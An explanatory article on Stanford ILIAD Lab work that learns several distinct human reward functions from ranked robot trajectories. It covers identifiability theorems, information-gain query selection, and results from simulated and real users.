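# Learning multimodal and heterogeneous human preferences at Stanford's ILIAD Lab

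## What it means for preferences to be multimodal

Preference-based reward learning is a way of teaching a robot what people want from it. Instead of programming the goal by hand, engineers show people examples of the robot's behaviour and ask which they like better. From the answers they work out a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour that people want more. The robot then aims for a high number. Researchers have usually taken it for granted that a single reward function lies behind all the answers. That is convenient and often false, because the answers may come from people who disagree, or from one person whose wishes change. When several distinct reward functions lie behind one body of answers, the reward is multimodal. (The word has nothing to do here with systems that handle images and sound as well as text.)

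Much of this work comes from the Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), which develops algorithms for AI agents that interact safely and reliably with people. Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science, heads the lab. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption of a single reward function and tried to recover several from answers that had not been sorted by reward function. Vivek Myers was an undergraduate in the lab at the time and Erdem Bıyık a doctoral student, according to the lab's *People* page. Their co-authors were Sadigh and Nima Anari, also of Stanford's computer science department. They presented the paper at the fifth Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021.

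### How a robot learns from comparisons

A trajectory is one complete run of a robot's behaviour, a sequence of states and actions: ξ = (s₀, a₀, …, s_T, a_T). Engineers choose in advance a list of measurable properties of trajectories, the features, written Φ(ξ). For an arm that puts fruit on a shelf, these might include how fast the arm moves and whether anything falls. The reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

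R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The features are known from the start, and the robot has to learn the weights ω, which express how much each feature matters and in which direction. A reward that is linear in the features can still favour an arm that moves at medium speed, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For their fruit-shelving robot, Myers and colleagues used as features both the speed y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product y(1 − y), which is largest at medium speed.

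*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks people to compare trajectories rather than demonstrate what they want, because people find it hard to steer an arm with many joints or perform an aggressive driving manoeuvre. They also find it hard to say how much numerical reward an action deserves. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu's 2019 dissertation at the University of California, Merced, found that drivers in a simulator tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, so a car that copied their driving would not have matched their preferences. The drivers believed that the style they had picked was their own.

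People do not answer comparisons with perfect consistency, so the robot needs a model of how they choose. The usual one for two options is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose a person gives weight 2 to nothing falling off the shelf and weight 1 to speed. In trajectory A, the arm moves at half speed and nothing falls, so R(A) = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. In trajectory B, the arm moves at full speed and knocks an apple down, so R(B) = 0 + 1 = 1. The model gives a probability of 12.2 / (12.2 + 2.7), or about 82%, that the person chooses A. This probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to both would not change it. If both weights double, the gap grows from 1.5 to 3 and the probability rises to 95%. Larger weights in the same proportions therefore describe a person who has the same tastes but chooses more consistently.

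The robot learns by using this formula in reverse, inferring the weights from the person's choices. It starts with a wide range of candidate weights. Each time the person picks A, the robot raises the probability of the candidates under which A was the likely choice and lowers the probability of the others, until most of the probability is on similar weights. Sadigh and colleagues had the system choose its own questions so that each answer would rule out as many candidates as possible.

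### One reward function, or several

All this assumes that there is one ω to find. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) aimed to learn "a human's preferences", meaning those of a single person. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues wrote in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that robots can learn "the right reward function by querying a human expert". The assumption is a sensible simplification for a robot that serves one person at one task, but it causes problems when engineers pool answers from several people. They have good reason to pool them, because human answers are expensive to collect and each one carries little information. Bıyık notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a Stanford dissertation that includes the 2021 work, that a comparison of two trajectories yields at most one bit.

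Myers and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf usually holds fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off it. The top shelf has some space, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The bottom shelf has plenty of space but normally holds only toys. No shelf is plainly correct, so reasonable people will choose differently.

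As an invented example, suppose we fit a single reward function to answers that come equally from two groups. The first group values the top shelf at 3, the middle at 0 and the bottom at −3, because they can't stand food among the toys. The second group values them at −3, 0 and 3. When the robot asks them to choose between the top and middle shelves, about 95% of the first group and about 5% of the second choose the top. The combined answers split evenly on this pair, and on the other two pairs as well. The reward function that fits best therefore gives all three shelves the same value, as if nobody cared where the banana goes, even though everyone cares a good deal. The robot is then as likely to use the middle shelf, which is nobody's first choice, as either of the others.

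A multimodal reward replaces the one set of weights with M sets. It has two parts:

- M reward functions, or modes, R_m(ξ) = ω_m · Φ(ξ), one for each m from 1 to M;
- M mixing coefficients α₁, …, α_M, which add up to 1.

Each answer comes from mode m with probability α_m, but the learning algorithm isn't given the mode. It has to recover both the weights and the coefficients α_m. In the invented example, M is 2, both coefficients are 0.5, and the two reward functions are mirror images.

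In this definition, all the modes share the same features, so people can disagree about how much each one matters, but no mode can reflect a concern that the engineers left out. Someone also has to choose M beforehand. A mixing coefficient measures a share of the answers, which need not match the share of people, because a person who answers twice as many questions counts twice. One person may have several modes, and many people may share one, although Myers and colleagues call each reward function an "expert", which suggests one per person.

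### What else could explain conflicting answers

Multimodal preferences differ from a single reward function with two peaks, as Bıyık shows with a driving example. A car begins a left turn across traffic while a truck hides an oncoming car. An aggressive driver speeds up and clears the junction in time. A timid driver creeps forward and brakes hard on seeing the other car. Both avoid a crash, but something halfway between might cause one. A nonlinear reward function can represent this, with high values for both styles and a low value in the middle. But it gives everyone the same ranking, either aggressive, timid, accident or timid, aggressive, accident. A multimodal reward allows both rankings in the same data.

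Disagreement is also different from noise, though the two can look alike. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make most of their mistakes when they value two options almost equally. A person in the invented example, with a gap of 6 between the top and bottom shelves, would give the "wrong" answer about once in 400 questions. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain an even split over that pair among people with such strong preferences. But an even split could also come from people who are indifferent, so separating the two cases takes richer answers. The formal definition also blurs the line between disagreement and noise slightly, because the size of the weights sets how consistently a person chooses. A careful person and a careless one with identical tastes therefore count as two modes.

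If engineers know which answers belong together, they can avoid the problem by fitting an ordinary reward function to each group. In the banana example, they could sort the data by preferred shelf. Myers and colleagues object that such labels are often unavailable. In a set of driving data, it is hard to say where timid driving ends and aggressive driving begins, and an engineer who draws that line by hand decides much of what the algorithm was supposed to learn.

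Myers and colleagues give two arguments against solving this by sorting answers by person, even though a name is easier to record than a driving style. First, it wastes data. If twenty people answer fifteen questions each, sorting by person produces twenty small learning problems, even if the twenty share only two sets of preferences and the answers of people with the same preferences could have been pooled. Second, and perhaps more important in their view, one person can have more than one mode. A usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. That driver's answers are still a mixture, and a single reward function fitted to them will describe neither the calm trips nor the rushed ones.

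The argument is a good reason not to treat each person as a separate group, but a weaker reason to ignore identity altogether, as the 2021 method does. Two answers from the same person are surely more likely to share a mode than two answers from different people, and an algorithm that doesn't know who gave each answer can't use that information.

### Preferences that change during a task

The multimodal reward model defined above treats each answer as a separate draw from the mixture. For the driver in a hurry, it could recover a calm reward function, a rushed one and the share of answers that comes from each, but not what makes the driver switch between them.

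Two years earlier, the lab had tried to jointly learn the reward functions and the switching between them in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Biyik and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration that included Sadigh. Basu's dissertation gives the full account. Its main example is a passenger whose autonomous car slows down to let a white car merge. The white car cuts in close and then drives slowly, and the annoyed passenger would now rather speed up and overtake. An algorithm designed to learn a single reward function would treat this change in preference as noise.

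They addressed this with hierarchical queries, which link short questions in a chain instead of asking each in isolation. The person first watches some driving, which is meant to set the mood. The person then chooses between two trajectories that continue from where that driving ended, and chooses again between two that continue from the end of the first choice. Because each scene continues the last, an answer can reflect what the other car has just done.

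Each mood has its own reward function, and within a mood the person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. Between questions the mood may change:

P(next mood is n, given mood m) ∝ G(m, n) × exp(U_n(ξ))

Here ξ is the trajectory the person has just experienced. U_n(ξ) measures how much better things would have gone in mood n. For example, a driver may think that a more aggressive approach would have kept the other car out. G is a table in which the designer specifies how readily people in general move between moods, for instance that a defensive driver becomes neutral more easily than offensive. Basu uses the term "reward dynamics" for the reward functions and the switching parameters together.

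The method worked moderately well in a simulation with two moods, five driving features and users who never made mistakes. After 600 actively chosen questions, the learned weights for the two moods scored 0.84 and 0.74 on a measure where 1 means they point in exactly the right direction. The switching parameters scored 0.60. Randomly chosen questions did about as well on the first mood and the switching parameters, but worse on the second mood, at 0.62.

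The test with people was less conclusive. Ten participants rated driving on a seven-point scale, and they rated trajectories that were optimal under the learned reward functions above altered and random versions. This is decent evidence that the method finds driving people like, but the study is poor evidence that the method detects changes in a person's preferences. The two reward functions learned for each person were nearly the same, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart, and the ratings did not depend significantly on mood. Basu's explanation is that legal driving occupies a small region of all possible reward functions, so the method used its questions to find that region and would have needed more to distinguish moods within it. Basu also concedes that the study failed to capture the emotions that make real drivers change their preferences.

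The approach also assumes that successive answers are related, because it uses one choice to predict the mood behind the next. That makes sense for one passenger on one journey, but in a pool of answers from strangers, the next answer may come from somebody else. Myers and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their method does not explain why preferences change, but it can take answers from one person or many, in any order.

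Sadigh also received a grant to study mixed groups of people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended $250,000 for the project, according to its public record of the award, *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023). The project's stated goal was to learn several reward functions together, as a mixture, by "eliciting comparisons from a mixed set of humans". Sadigh then planned to examine how robust such models are, since people in dangerous situations often behave in ways that a learned reward function does not explain. The Institute posted the record in February 2023, but the money probably came earlier, because the 2021 paper already acknowledges a grant from the Institute, along with support from the National Science Foundation and the US defence research agency DARPA. In that paper, though, Myers and colleagues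 asked people to rank six trajectories instead of comparing two.

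## Why rankings can separate groups that pairwise comparisons cannot

Myers and colleagues switched to rankings because pairwise comparisons can hide the disagreement they wanted to recover. As in the banana example, strong disagreement can look like indifference, and more comparisons don't help because the model is not identifiable. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different frequencies of answers, so that unlimited data would reveal the true setting. If two settings predict the same frequencies, no algorithm can use the answers to tell which is correct.

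The definition ignores two differences that don't matter. One is whether the timid mode is number 1 and the aggressive mode number 2, or the reverse. The other is a constant added to every reward in a mode.

### A split that pairs conceal

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives a simple example of how pairwise comparisons can fail. The paper studies language models, but for this question it uses the same linear reward as the robotics papers. Suppose that half of the people have weights β and the other half have −β. If someone in the first half picks A over B with probability p, someone in the second half does so with probability 1 − p, and the average is ½. This holds for every pair and every β, so the splits would be just as even if β were twice as large, or if it were zero and everybody were indifferent.

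In an invented, milder version of the banana example, one group values trajectories A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group values them at −2, 0 and 2. The first group chooses A over B 88% of the time and A over C 98% of the time, while the second group makes those choices 12% and 2% of the time. Across both groups combined, each trajectory in every pair is again chosen half the time.

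Now the robot offers all three options and asks for the favourite. In the first group, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, so people choose B with probability 1/8.52, or about 12%. The second group has the rewards for A and C swapped, so people there also choose B 12% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, they would choose B 33% of the time. Most people in both groups rank B second, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal this because, across the two groups combined, B is preferred to A half the time and to C half the time.

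### What a ranking adds

For a complete ranking x = (x₁, …, x_K), from best to worst, Myers and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model. The person picks the best of the K trajectories, then the best of the rest, and so on:

P(x | mode m) = ∏ᵢ exp(R_m(xᵢ)) / (exp(R_m(xᵢ)) + exp(R_m(xᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(R_m(x_K)))

The product runs over i from 1 to K. With K = 2 it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of seeing a ranking is then an average over the modes, weighted by the mixing coefficients:

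P(x) = α₁ P(x | mode 1) + … + α_M P(x | mode M)

In the invented example, the orders A-B-C and C-B-A each appear about 38% of the time, and the other four orders appear about 6% of the time each. Indifferent people would produce each of the six orders about 17% of the time.

In the mixture model, each ranking comes from a single mode. A ranking of six trajectories therefore gives fifteen pairwise comparisons from the same mode, whereas fifteen separate comparisons in a pool may each come from a different one.

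### How many trajectories a ranking needs

Rankings of three items can show that a population contains two groups, but they don't always determine what each group prefers. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that a mixture of k modes over at most 2k − 1 items is not identifiable, even from complete rankings. A two-mode mixture over three items is therefore not identifiable.

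Their construction makes two of the three items interchangeable. For example, suppose that in one population, 70% of the answers come from a mode that ranks item A first 40% of the time, and 30% from a mode that does so 80% of the time. In another population, 20% of the answers come from a mode that ranks A first 20% of the time, and 80% from a mode that does so 60% of the time. Both populations rank A first in 52% of answers, second in 29% and last in 19%. Since every mode treats the other two items alike, each of the six possible rankings is exactly as common in one population as in the other. An analyst therefore could not determine from any number of rankings whether the larger group makes up 70% or 80%.

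From four items upwards, Zhao and colleagues proved that two modes are identifiable without exception. For more modes they proved something weaker. A mixture of k modes over m items is generically identifiable if m is at least 6 and

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

"Generically" means that any exceptions together have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would hit one with probability zero. For n items, the bound is ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! modes, which gives 2 modes for six items, 6 for eight and 24 for ten. Seven items give the same bound as six. With eight items and k = 5 or 6 modes, exceptions certainly exist, because eight is less than 2k − 1.

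Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, in which Gormley and Murphy fitted four modes to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the modes as voting blocs. Four modes over five items are not identifiable, and the generic guarantee requires at least six items. A different set of blocs might therefore explain the same votes equally well.

Even where the guarantee applies, it assumes unlimited data. Parameters close to an exception are identifiable in principle, but they predict nearly the same ranking frequencies as some very different parameters, so it can take very many rankings to tell the two apart.

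### From a fixed list to a large collection

In the 2016 theorems, every answer ranks the whole set of items. This doesn't suit a robot that chooses its own questions, because if there are six trajectories and each question shows all six, there is only one question to ask. Myers and colleagues wanted to choose six at a time from hundreds, so they extended the generic result to queries of size K drawn from a larger set. The same bound, M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, applies.

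The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two different parameter settings predict the same answers to every query of size K. The settings must differ either in a mixing coefficient or in the difference between the rewards that some mode assigns to two particular trajectories. Some query of size K contains both trajectories. A Plackett-Luce model restricted to those K items is still a Plackett-Luce model with the same rewards, so the two settings give different mixtures over the K items that predict the same rankings, which contradicts the earlier theorem.

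The word "generic" in this argument needs more explanation. Zhao and colleagues let the value of each item vary freely, and exceptions to their result are rare among all such values. Linear reward functions may produce only a small subset of these values, which could in principle consist largely of exceptions. This is not a problem if the trajectories in a query differ in at least K − 1 independent ways, because the weights can then produce any combination of K rewards, up to a constant. The two robot tasks in the 2021 paper have 8 and 13 features, enough to make this possible when K is 6.

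Under the bound, rankings of six items are long enough for two modes, but three modes require rankings of eight. Two modes need fewer than six items, since Zhao and Xia (2019) had proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that rankings of any four items from a larger set identify them. Myers and colleagues chose six partly because a longer ranking carries more information. They also ran a simulation with five modes and rankings of six, which their guarantee doesn't cover, and they concede that rankings long enough for many modes may take people too much time.

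### When one choice among three is enough

Chidambaram and colleagues present another result that seems to conflict with this. They write that if each person makes a single choice among three options, the answers determine the whole distribution of weights in the population, however many modes it has. But Zhao and Xia proved that choices among up to three items are not enough to identify even two modes.

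The two results make different assumptions about how an item's value is determined. If each item's value can vary freely, every new item adds an unknown for each mode. If rewards are instead linear in known features, a new trajectory adds no unknowns, because its reward follows from weights the robot is already trying to learn. Each new set of options then further tests those same few weights.

The three-option theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved it for consumers choosing among products. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, it has four conditions:

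- Each question offers at least three options.
- The features of every option vary over an open set around zero, which means that they can change a little in any direction, independently of one another.
- People's weights are independent of the features they see. A system that showed fast driving mainly to people who like speed would break this condition.
- The moments of the distribution of weights (the averages of powers of their size) are finite and don't grow too fast. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this, and so does any finite set of modes.

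A short calculation shows why the third option matters. Let one option have small features x and let the others have features of zero. A person with weights β picks it from a pair, or from a set of three, with probability

pair: 1/2 + (β·x)/4 + 0 × (β·x)² + …

three: 1/3 + 2(β·x)/9 + (β·x)²/27 + …

In a population split between β and −β, the terms in β·x cancel. The squared terms don't, because (−β·x)² equals (β·x)². The formula for pairs has no squared term, so only the set of three shows that people have strong preferences in opposite directions.

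The conditions are hard for a robot to meet. The fruit-shelving robot's features y and y(1 − y) can't vary independently because both depend on its speed, and the recorded trajectories have only three speeds. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so three-way choices might still work there, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in the chosen features, while the results for freely varying items don't require this.

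Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who chose between phrases describing personality. Each user had one of three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and answered only once. Their method learns a separate language model for each group. With three-way choices, the best of these models for each opposed personality predicted 58% of its choices. With pairs, the figures were 52% and 55%. For the remaining personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Models trained with the true group labels and plenty of data reached 76% and 77% on the opposed personalities. The gain on the opposed personalities is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest, and some of it may reflect the extra information in a choice among three.

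### Are pairs really insufficient?

The counterexample from Chidambaram and colleagues is enough to make a model non-identifiable in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that such exceptions are common. It therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that binary comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset.

In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons if there are at least five items. This means that, outside a set of parameters of measure zero, the comparison frequencies determine the parameters up to swapping the two modes' labels. The result is plausible because five items form ten pairs, which give ten observable frequencies for nine unknowns: four relative values for each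 mode and one mixing coefficient. Four items give only six frequencies for seven unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove the result.

Two groups with exactly opposite preferences belong to that exceptional set even when they differ in size. Suppose the first group in the example with A, B and C makes up 60% of the population and its mirror image 40%. People then choose A over B about 58% of the time and A over C about 60%. A population in which 20% share the first group's tastes and 80% are indifferent gives the same figures for every pair. Yet giving everyone the first group's favorite would go against the tastes of 40% of the first population and of nobody in the second.

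Few real groups are opposed on every feature in exactly equal measure, so the claim that "pairs are not enough" is too general. But groups can be nearly opposite on a divisive question, and separating them may then take more data than researchers can collect. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much data is enough, and their proof covers only two modes.

### If the system knows who answered

The argument against pairs also depends on the answers being anonymous, with no two known to come from the same person. This anonymity is often a decision about what to record. Anyone who collects answers through user accounts could record which ones came from the same person.

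With enough answers from one person, a mixture model isn't necessary. Chidambaram and colleagues note that under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal β · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)). Each pair therefore gives one linear equation in that person's weights, β, and a sufficiently varied set of pairs determines all of them. They object that the number of pairs must grow with the number of features, which makes the approach impractical for rich reward models. That is a fair objection to learning each person's weights separately, but finding out whether a population is divided takes far fewer answers per person.

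*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that two can be enough. For any one question, it distinguishes the average preference, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that are ties or refusals but get recorded as choices because the interface requires one. Anonymous pairs reveal only the average. An even split could mean that everyone answers at random, that half the people firmly prefer one option and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and everyone guesses because the interface requires a choice.

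Repeating the question to the same person separates lasting disagreement from the rest. Saravanan and colleagues code the two choices as +1 and −1 and define lasting disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their expected answer. They then prove that

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

In the original example with two equal groups, two people chosen at random disagree about A and C half the time. One person who answers the question twice gives different answers only 3.5% of the time, so τ is about 0.93. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50% and τ would be zero. We can therefore detect the split from two pairwise answers per person if we know which answers came from the same person, but not from any number of anonymous answers. Repetition doesn't distinguish random answers from hidden ties, so people also need the option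 to abstain.

It makes sense for a designer to average out noise, personalize when disagreement is lasting, and ask again or hold back when people see no clear winner. In simulations where all three situations produced the same anonymous answers, a rule based only on those answers did little better than chance at choosing among these actions. The rule chose reliably when the simulations included repeated questions and an option to abstain.

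These proofs don't rely on Bradley-Terry or linear rewards, but they assume that a person's two answers are independent given that person's type. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. The measure also quantifies how much people differ on one question without recovering the reward functions behind the difference. Lasting disagreement doesn't have to be about values, since people may persistently read the instructions differently.

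Knowing who answered also helps less when that person has several modes, like the usually timid driver, because two of their answers may come from different reward functions. A ranking avoids most of this problem because a person normally completes it in one sitting and in one mood. It also works when nobody has recorded who answered.

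## How the method recovers the reward functions, and how well it worked

After every ranking, the robot in Myers and colleagues' method updates its estimate of each mode's weights and share of the answers. It then searches for the six trajectories whose ranking would probably be most informative.

### Learning from each ranking

With two modes and eight features, the robot has to learn sixteen weights and one free mixing coefficient, together written Θ. Myers and colleagues start with a prior, a set of assumptions made before any answers arrive. They assume that each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every split of the answers between the modes is equally likely. Because larger weights mean that a person chooses more consistently, the prior also includes an assumption about how consistent people are. An engineer who knows the task could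 choose a more specific prior.

After n rankings, the probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to each ranking received:

P(Θ | answers) ∝ P(Θ) × P(x₁ | Q₁, Θ) × … × P(xₙ | Qₙ, Θ)

Here Q is a query, x is the ranking given in response, and each factor after the first comes from the Plackett-Luce mixture. The right-hand side is easy to calculate for any one setting, but the distribution it describes is hard to sample from directly, so the robot uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method. A chain starts at some setting and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new setting is more probable, the chain moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new setting's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability.

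Myers and colleagues run 100 chains for 200 steps each and keep only the last setting from each chain, whereas the usual practice is to run one long chain, discard the beginning and keep a sample every so many steps. They use many chains because the distribution for a mixture has separate peaks, and a single chain can get stuck near one of them. Their illustration has one feature, two modes with equal shares and two contradictory answers. The first answer ranks a trajectory with feature value 50 above one with −50, and the second reverses the ranking. The obvious explanation is that one mode has a positive weight and the other a negative weight, but either could be mode 1, so the distribution has two peaks. They took 100 samples from one chain of 2,000 steps and another 100 from 100 chains of 20 steps. The samples from the short chains were spread much more evenly over the peaks.

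The two peaks in this illustration describe the same pair of reward functions with the labels swapped, so missing one of them would do no harm. Missing a peak that describes different preferences would make the robot too confident in the explanation it had found. Swapped labels do matter for the final estimate, because averaging over all the samples would blend mode 1 with mode 2 and produce the single compromise reward that the method is supposed to avoid. In their experiments, Myers and colleagues use the single most likely setting to measure errors in the weights and to train policies.

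### Scoring a question by information gain

The robot scores a possible query by its information gain, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about Θ. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

gain(Q) = H(x | Q) − average over Θ of H(x | Q, Θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the robot's current uncertainty about the ranking it will get, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the true parameters were known. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict now but could if it knew what people wanted.

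In an invented example, the robot considers two settings equally likely, and each question offers two options. On question A, people split evenly under both settings. On question B, they choose the first option 95% of the time under one setting and 5% under the other. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is one bit for either question. Knowing the true setting would leave the full bit for A, so the gain is zero. For B it would leave only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

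With one reward function, the second term measures how unsure the person is of their answer, so information gain favours questions that people find easy, as Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019. In a mixture, the second term also includes uncertainty about which reward function the answer will come from. If the robot has already learned that 60% of answers favour the top shelf and 40% the bottom one, asking about those shelves again provides little information, even if each person is sure of their answer.

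Six trajectories have 720 possible orders, so calculating the gain exactly for many queries would be slow. The robot estimates it from the 100 sampled settings. For each setting Θᵢ it simulates one ranking xᵢ, and then it computes

score(Q) = (1/100) Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | Q, Θᵢ) / average over j of P(xᵢ | Q, Θⱼ)]

The score is high when each setting predicts rankings that the others consider unlikely.

The robot can't score every query either, because there are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six trajectories from 1,000. Instead it uses simulated annealing, which starts from one query, swaps one trajectory at a time and keeps changes that improve the score. Early on it also accepts many changes that lower the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre query, and it accepts fewer of these as the search goes on. Ten searches of 30 steps each examine roughly 300 queries, and the robot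 asks the best one it has found, which is probably good but very unlikely to be the best of all.

### Why volume removal chooses bad questions

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used the lab's earlier rule, volume removal, to rule out as many candidate weights as possible. That goal sounds similar, but the rule measures the lost probability before rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the robot shows a person two identical trajectories, every candidate predicts each answer with probability one half, so any answer halves the probability of every candidate. The rule counts this as removing half the volume, although rescaling returns every probability to its original value.

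Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a question is a global optimum of the rule. In the invented example, A and B score equally under volume removal, because the rule measures only how unpredictable the answer is, not why. The researchers also describe a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Under volume removal, the robot would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. An accurate answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference. Rankings make this worse, since a person would have to put six such trajectories in order. Bıyık notes in his dissertation that the rule works in practice only because the search usually stops at a local optimum instead of reaching the useless global one.

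Tests with people supported the change of rule. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people answer questions about simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and 12 answer questions about a wheeled, one-armed Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a mixed order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated ones. Giving people an "about equal" option improves volume removal considerably, but information gain still learns faster, according to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020).

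### Choosing one question at a time

Both rules are greedy, meaning they choose the best next question without planning the ones after it. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard even for one reward function and pairwise comparisons, so no known algorithm does it efficiently as the problem grows.

In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that greedily choosing questions by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. Their proof used submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which a question adds less when the robot has already asked others. Greedy choice then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result for the same number of questions. But the proof works only if the robot fixes all its questions in advance. If the robot sees each answer before choosing the next question, an early answer can make a later question more valuable.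 For example, a greedy robot may never ask a question that reveals little about people's preferences but shows which of fifty follow-up questions would identify them.

Myers and colleagues therefore offer no such guarantee in the 2021 paper, and they acknowledge that greedy choice can do much worse than the best sequence in contrived cases. Volume removal does have a guarantee for adaptive questioning, but Bıyık points out that it applies to the volume removed, which is a poor measure of how much the robot has learned. The case for information gain is therefore mostly experimental.

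### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In LunarLander, a standard simulation, a spacecraft must land on a pad. They generated ten random reward functions, trained a policy for each and recorded 100 runs of each policy, which gave 1,000 trajectories. For the banana task, they recorded 351 trajectories of a real Fetch robot, covering every combination of three shelves, three speeds, three grip points on the banana and thirteen positions on the shelf. The main simulations used two modes and rankings of six trajectories.

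They first compared a model with one reward function and a model with two, using 100 simulated pairs of people and 15 randomly chosen queries per pair. The error in the two-mode model's weights fell as it received more rankings. The one-mode model's median error stayed roughly level, and its mean error rose because of pairs with very different weights. This confirms that the algorithm can separate two modes, but the one-mode model could not have had the lower error, because the error measure compares its single set of weights with both true sets. Even the best compromise leaves an error of half the squared distance between the true sets. The simulated people also answered exactly as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, which real people may not.

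The comparison of query rules, which used 75 simulated pairs, is more informative because all three rules supplied data to the same two-mode model. It again measured the error in the weights, and also the log-likelihood of answers to new queries, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the rankings people choose. On LunarLander, information gain did significantly better than both random queries and volume removal on both measures, and volume removal did worse than random queries. To reach the same final log-likelihood, information gain needed about 35% less data than random queries and about 60% less than volume removal.

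On the Fetch task, choosing queries by information gain required about 25% less data than either alternative by the same standard, but the error of the weights did not differ significantly. Myers and colleagues suggest that the collection of trajectories may be too small, or that nearly every trajectory may have an extreme value on some feature, which makes even random queries informative. Either would reduce the benefit of choosing queries carefully.

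Information gain also counts knowledge that may never affect what a robot does. *APReL* (2021), a software library for preference-based learning, includes an alternative based on regret, which aims to find the best behaviour instead of the full reward function. Myers and colleagues did not test this alternative, but they checked whether better-learned weights led to better behaviour. For each of 150 simulated reward functions on LunarLander, they trained a policy on the learned weights and scored it with the true ones. Policies learned through information gain scored significantly higher than those learned through random queries (p < 0.05), although scores varied widely across reward functions. They did not repeat this on the Fetch robot, where training by trial and error would have been impractical and unsafe.

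### More modes, and the wrong number of modes

Information gain beat the alternatives by a wide margin on both measures in the simulation with five modes and rankings of six items, a case the paper's guarantee doesn't cover. The task had only three features, so there were few weights to learn, but the result shows that the method can be useful beyond the guarantee.

The margin is this large partly because of the experiment's design. Of the 1,110 artificial trajectories, 1,000 had features packed closely around zero. We calculate that more than half of all random queries would contain only those near-identical trajectories, and their rankings would be mostly noise. This gives a large advantage to a rule that avoids such queries. A robot with many redundant recordings would benefit similarly from the rule, but one with a varied collection would benefit less.

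Engineers must choose the number of modes, M, before they know how many there are, but overestimating M seems safe for prediction. On the same artificial task, Myers and colleagues fitted models with one, three, five and seven modes to answers from five modes. The models with five and seven modes predicted new answers best, and only the model with one mode was significantly worse.

The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to identify the groups. A seven-mode model of five groups has to split a group, duplicate one or add a mode with a tiny share, and this barely lowers the log-likelihood. Myers and colleagues could not compare errors in the weights, because when a model has the wrong number of modes, they can't be matched one-to-one with the true modes. They suggest elsewhere that engineers could find the true number by fitting models with several values of M and comparing them.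 Their own test gives little support for that, since models with three, five and seven modes were hard to tell apart.

### Results with real people

The two user studies took place online during the pandemic. Participants watched six clips at a time and clicked on them in order of preference. Each person in the LunarLander study, and each pair of people in the Fetch study, answered 15 queries chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random, and 10 more random ones used for testing. Myers and colleagues left out volume removal to save participants' time, because it had done worse than random queries in simulation.

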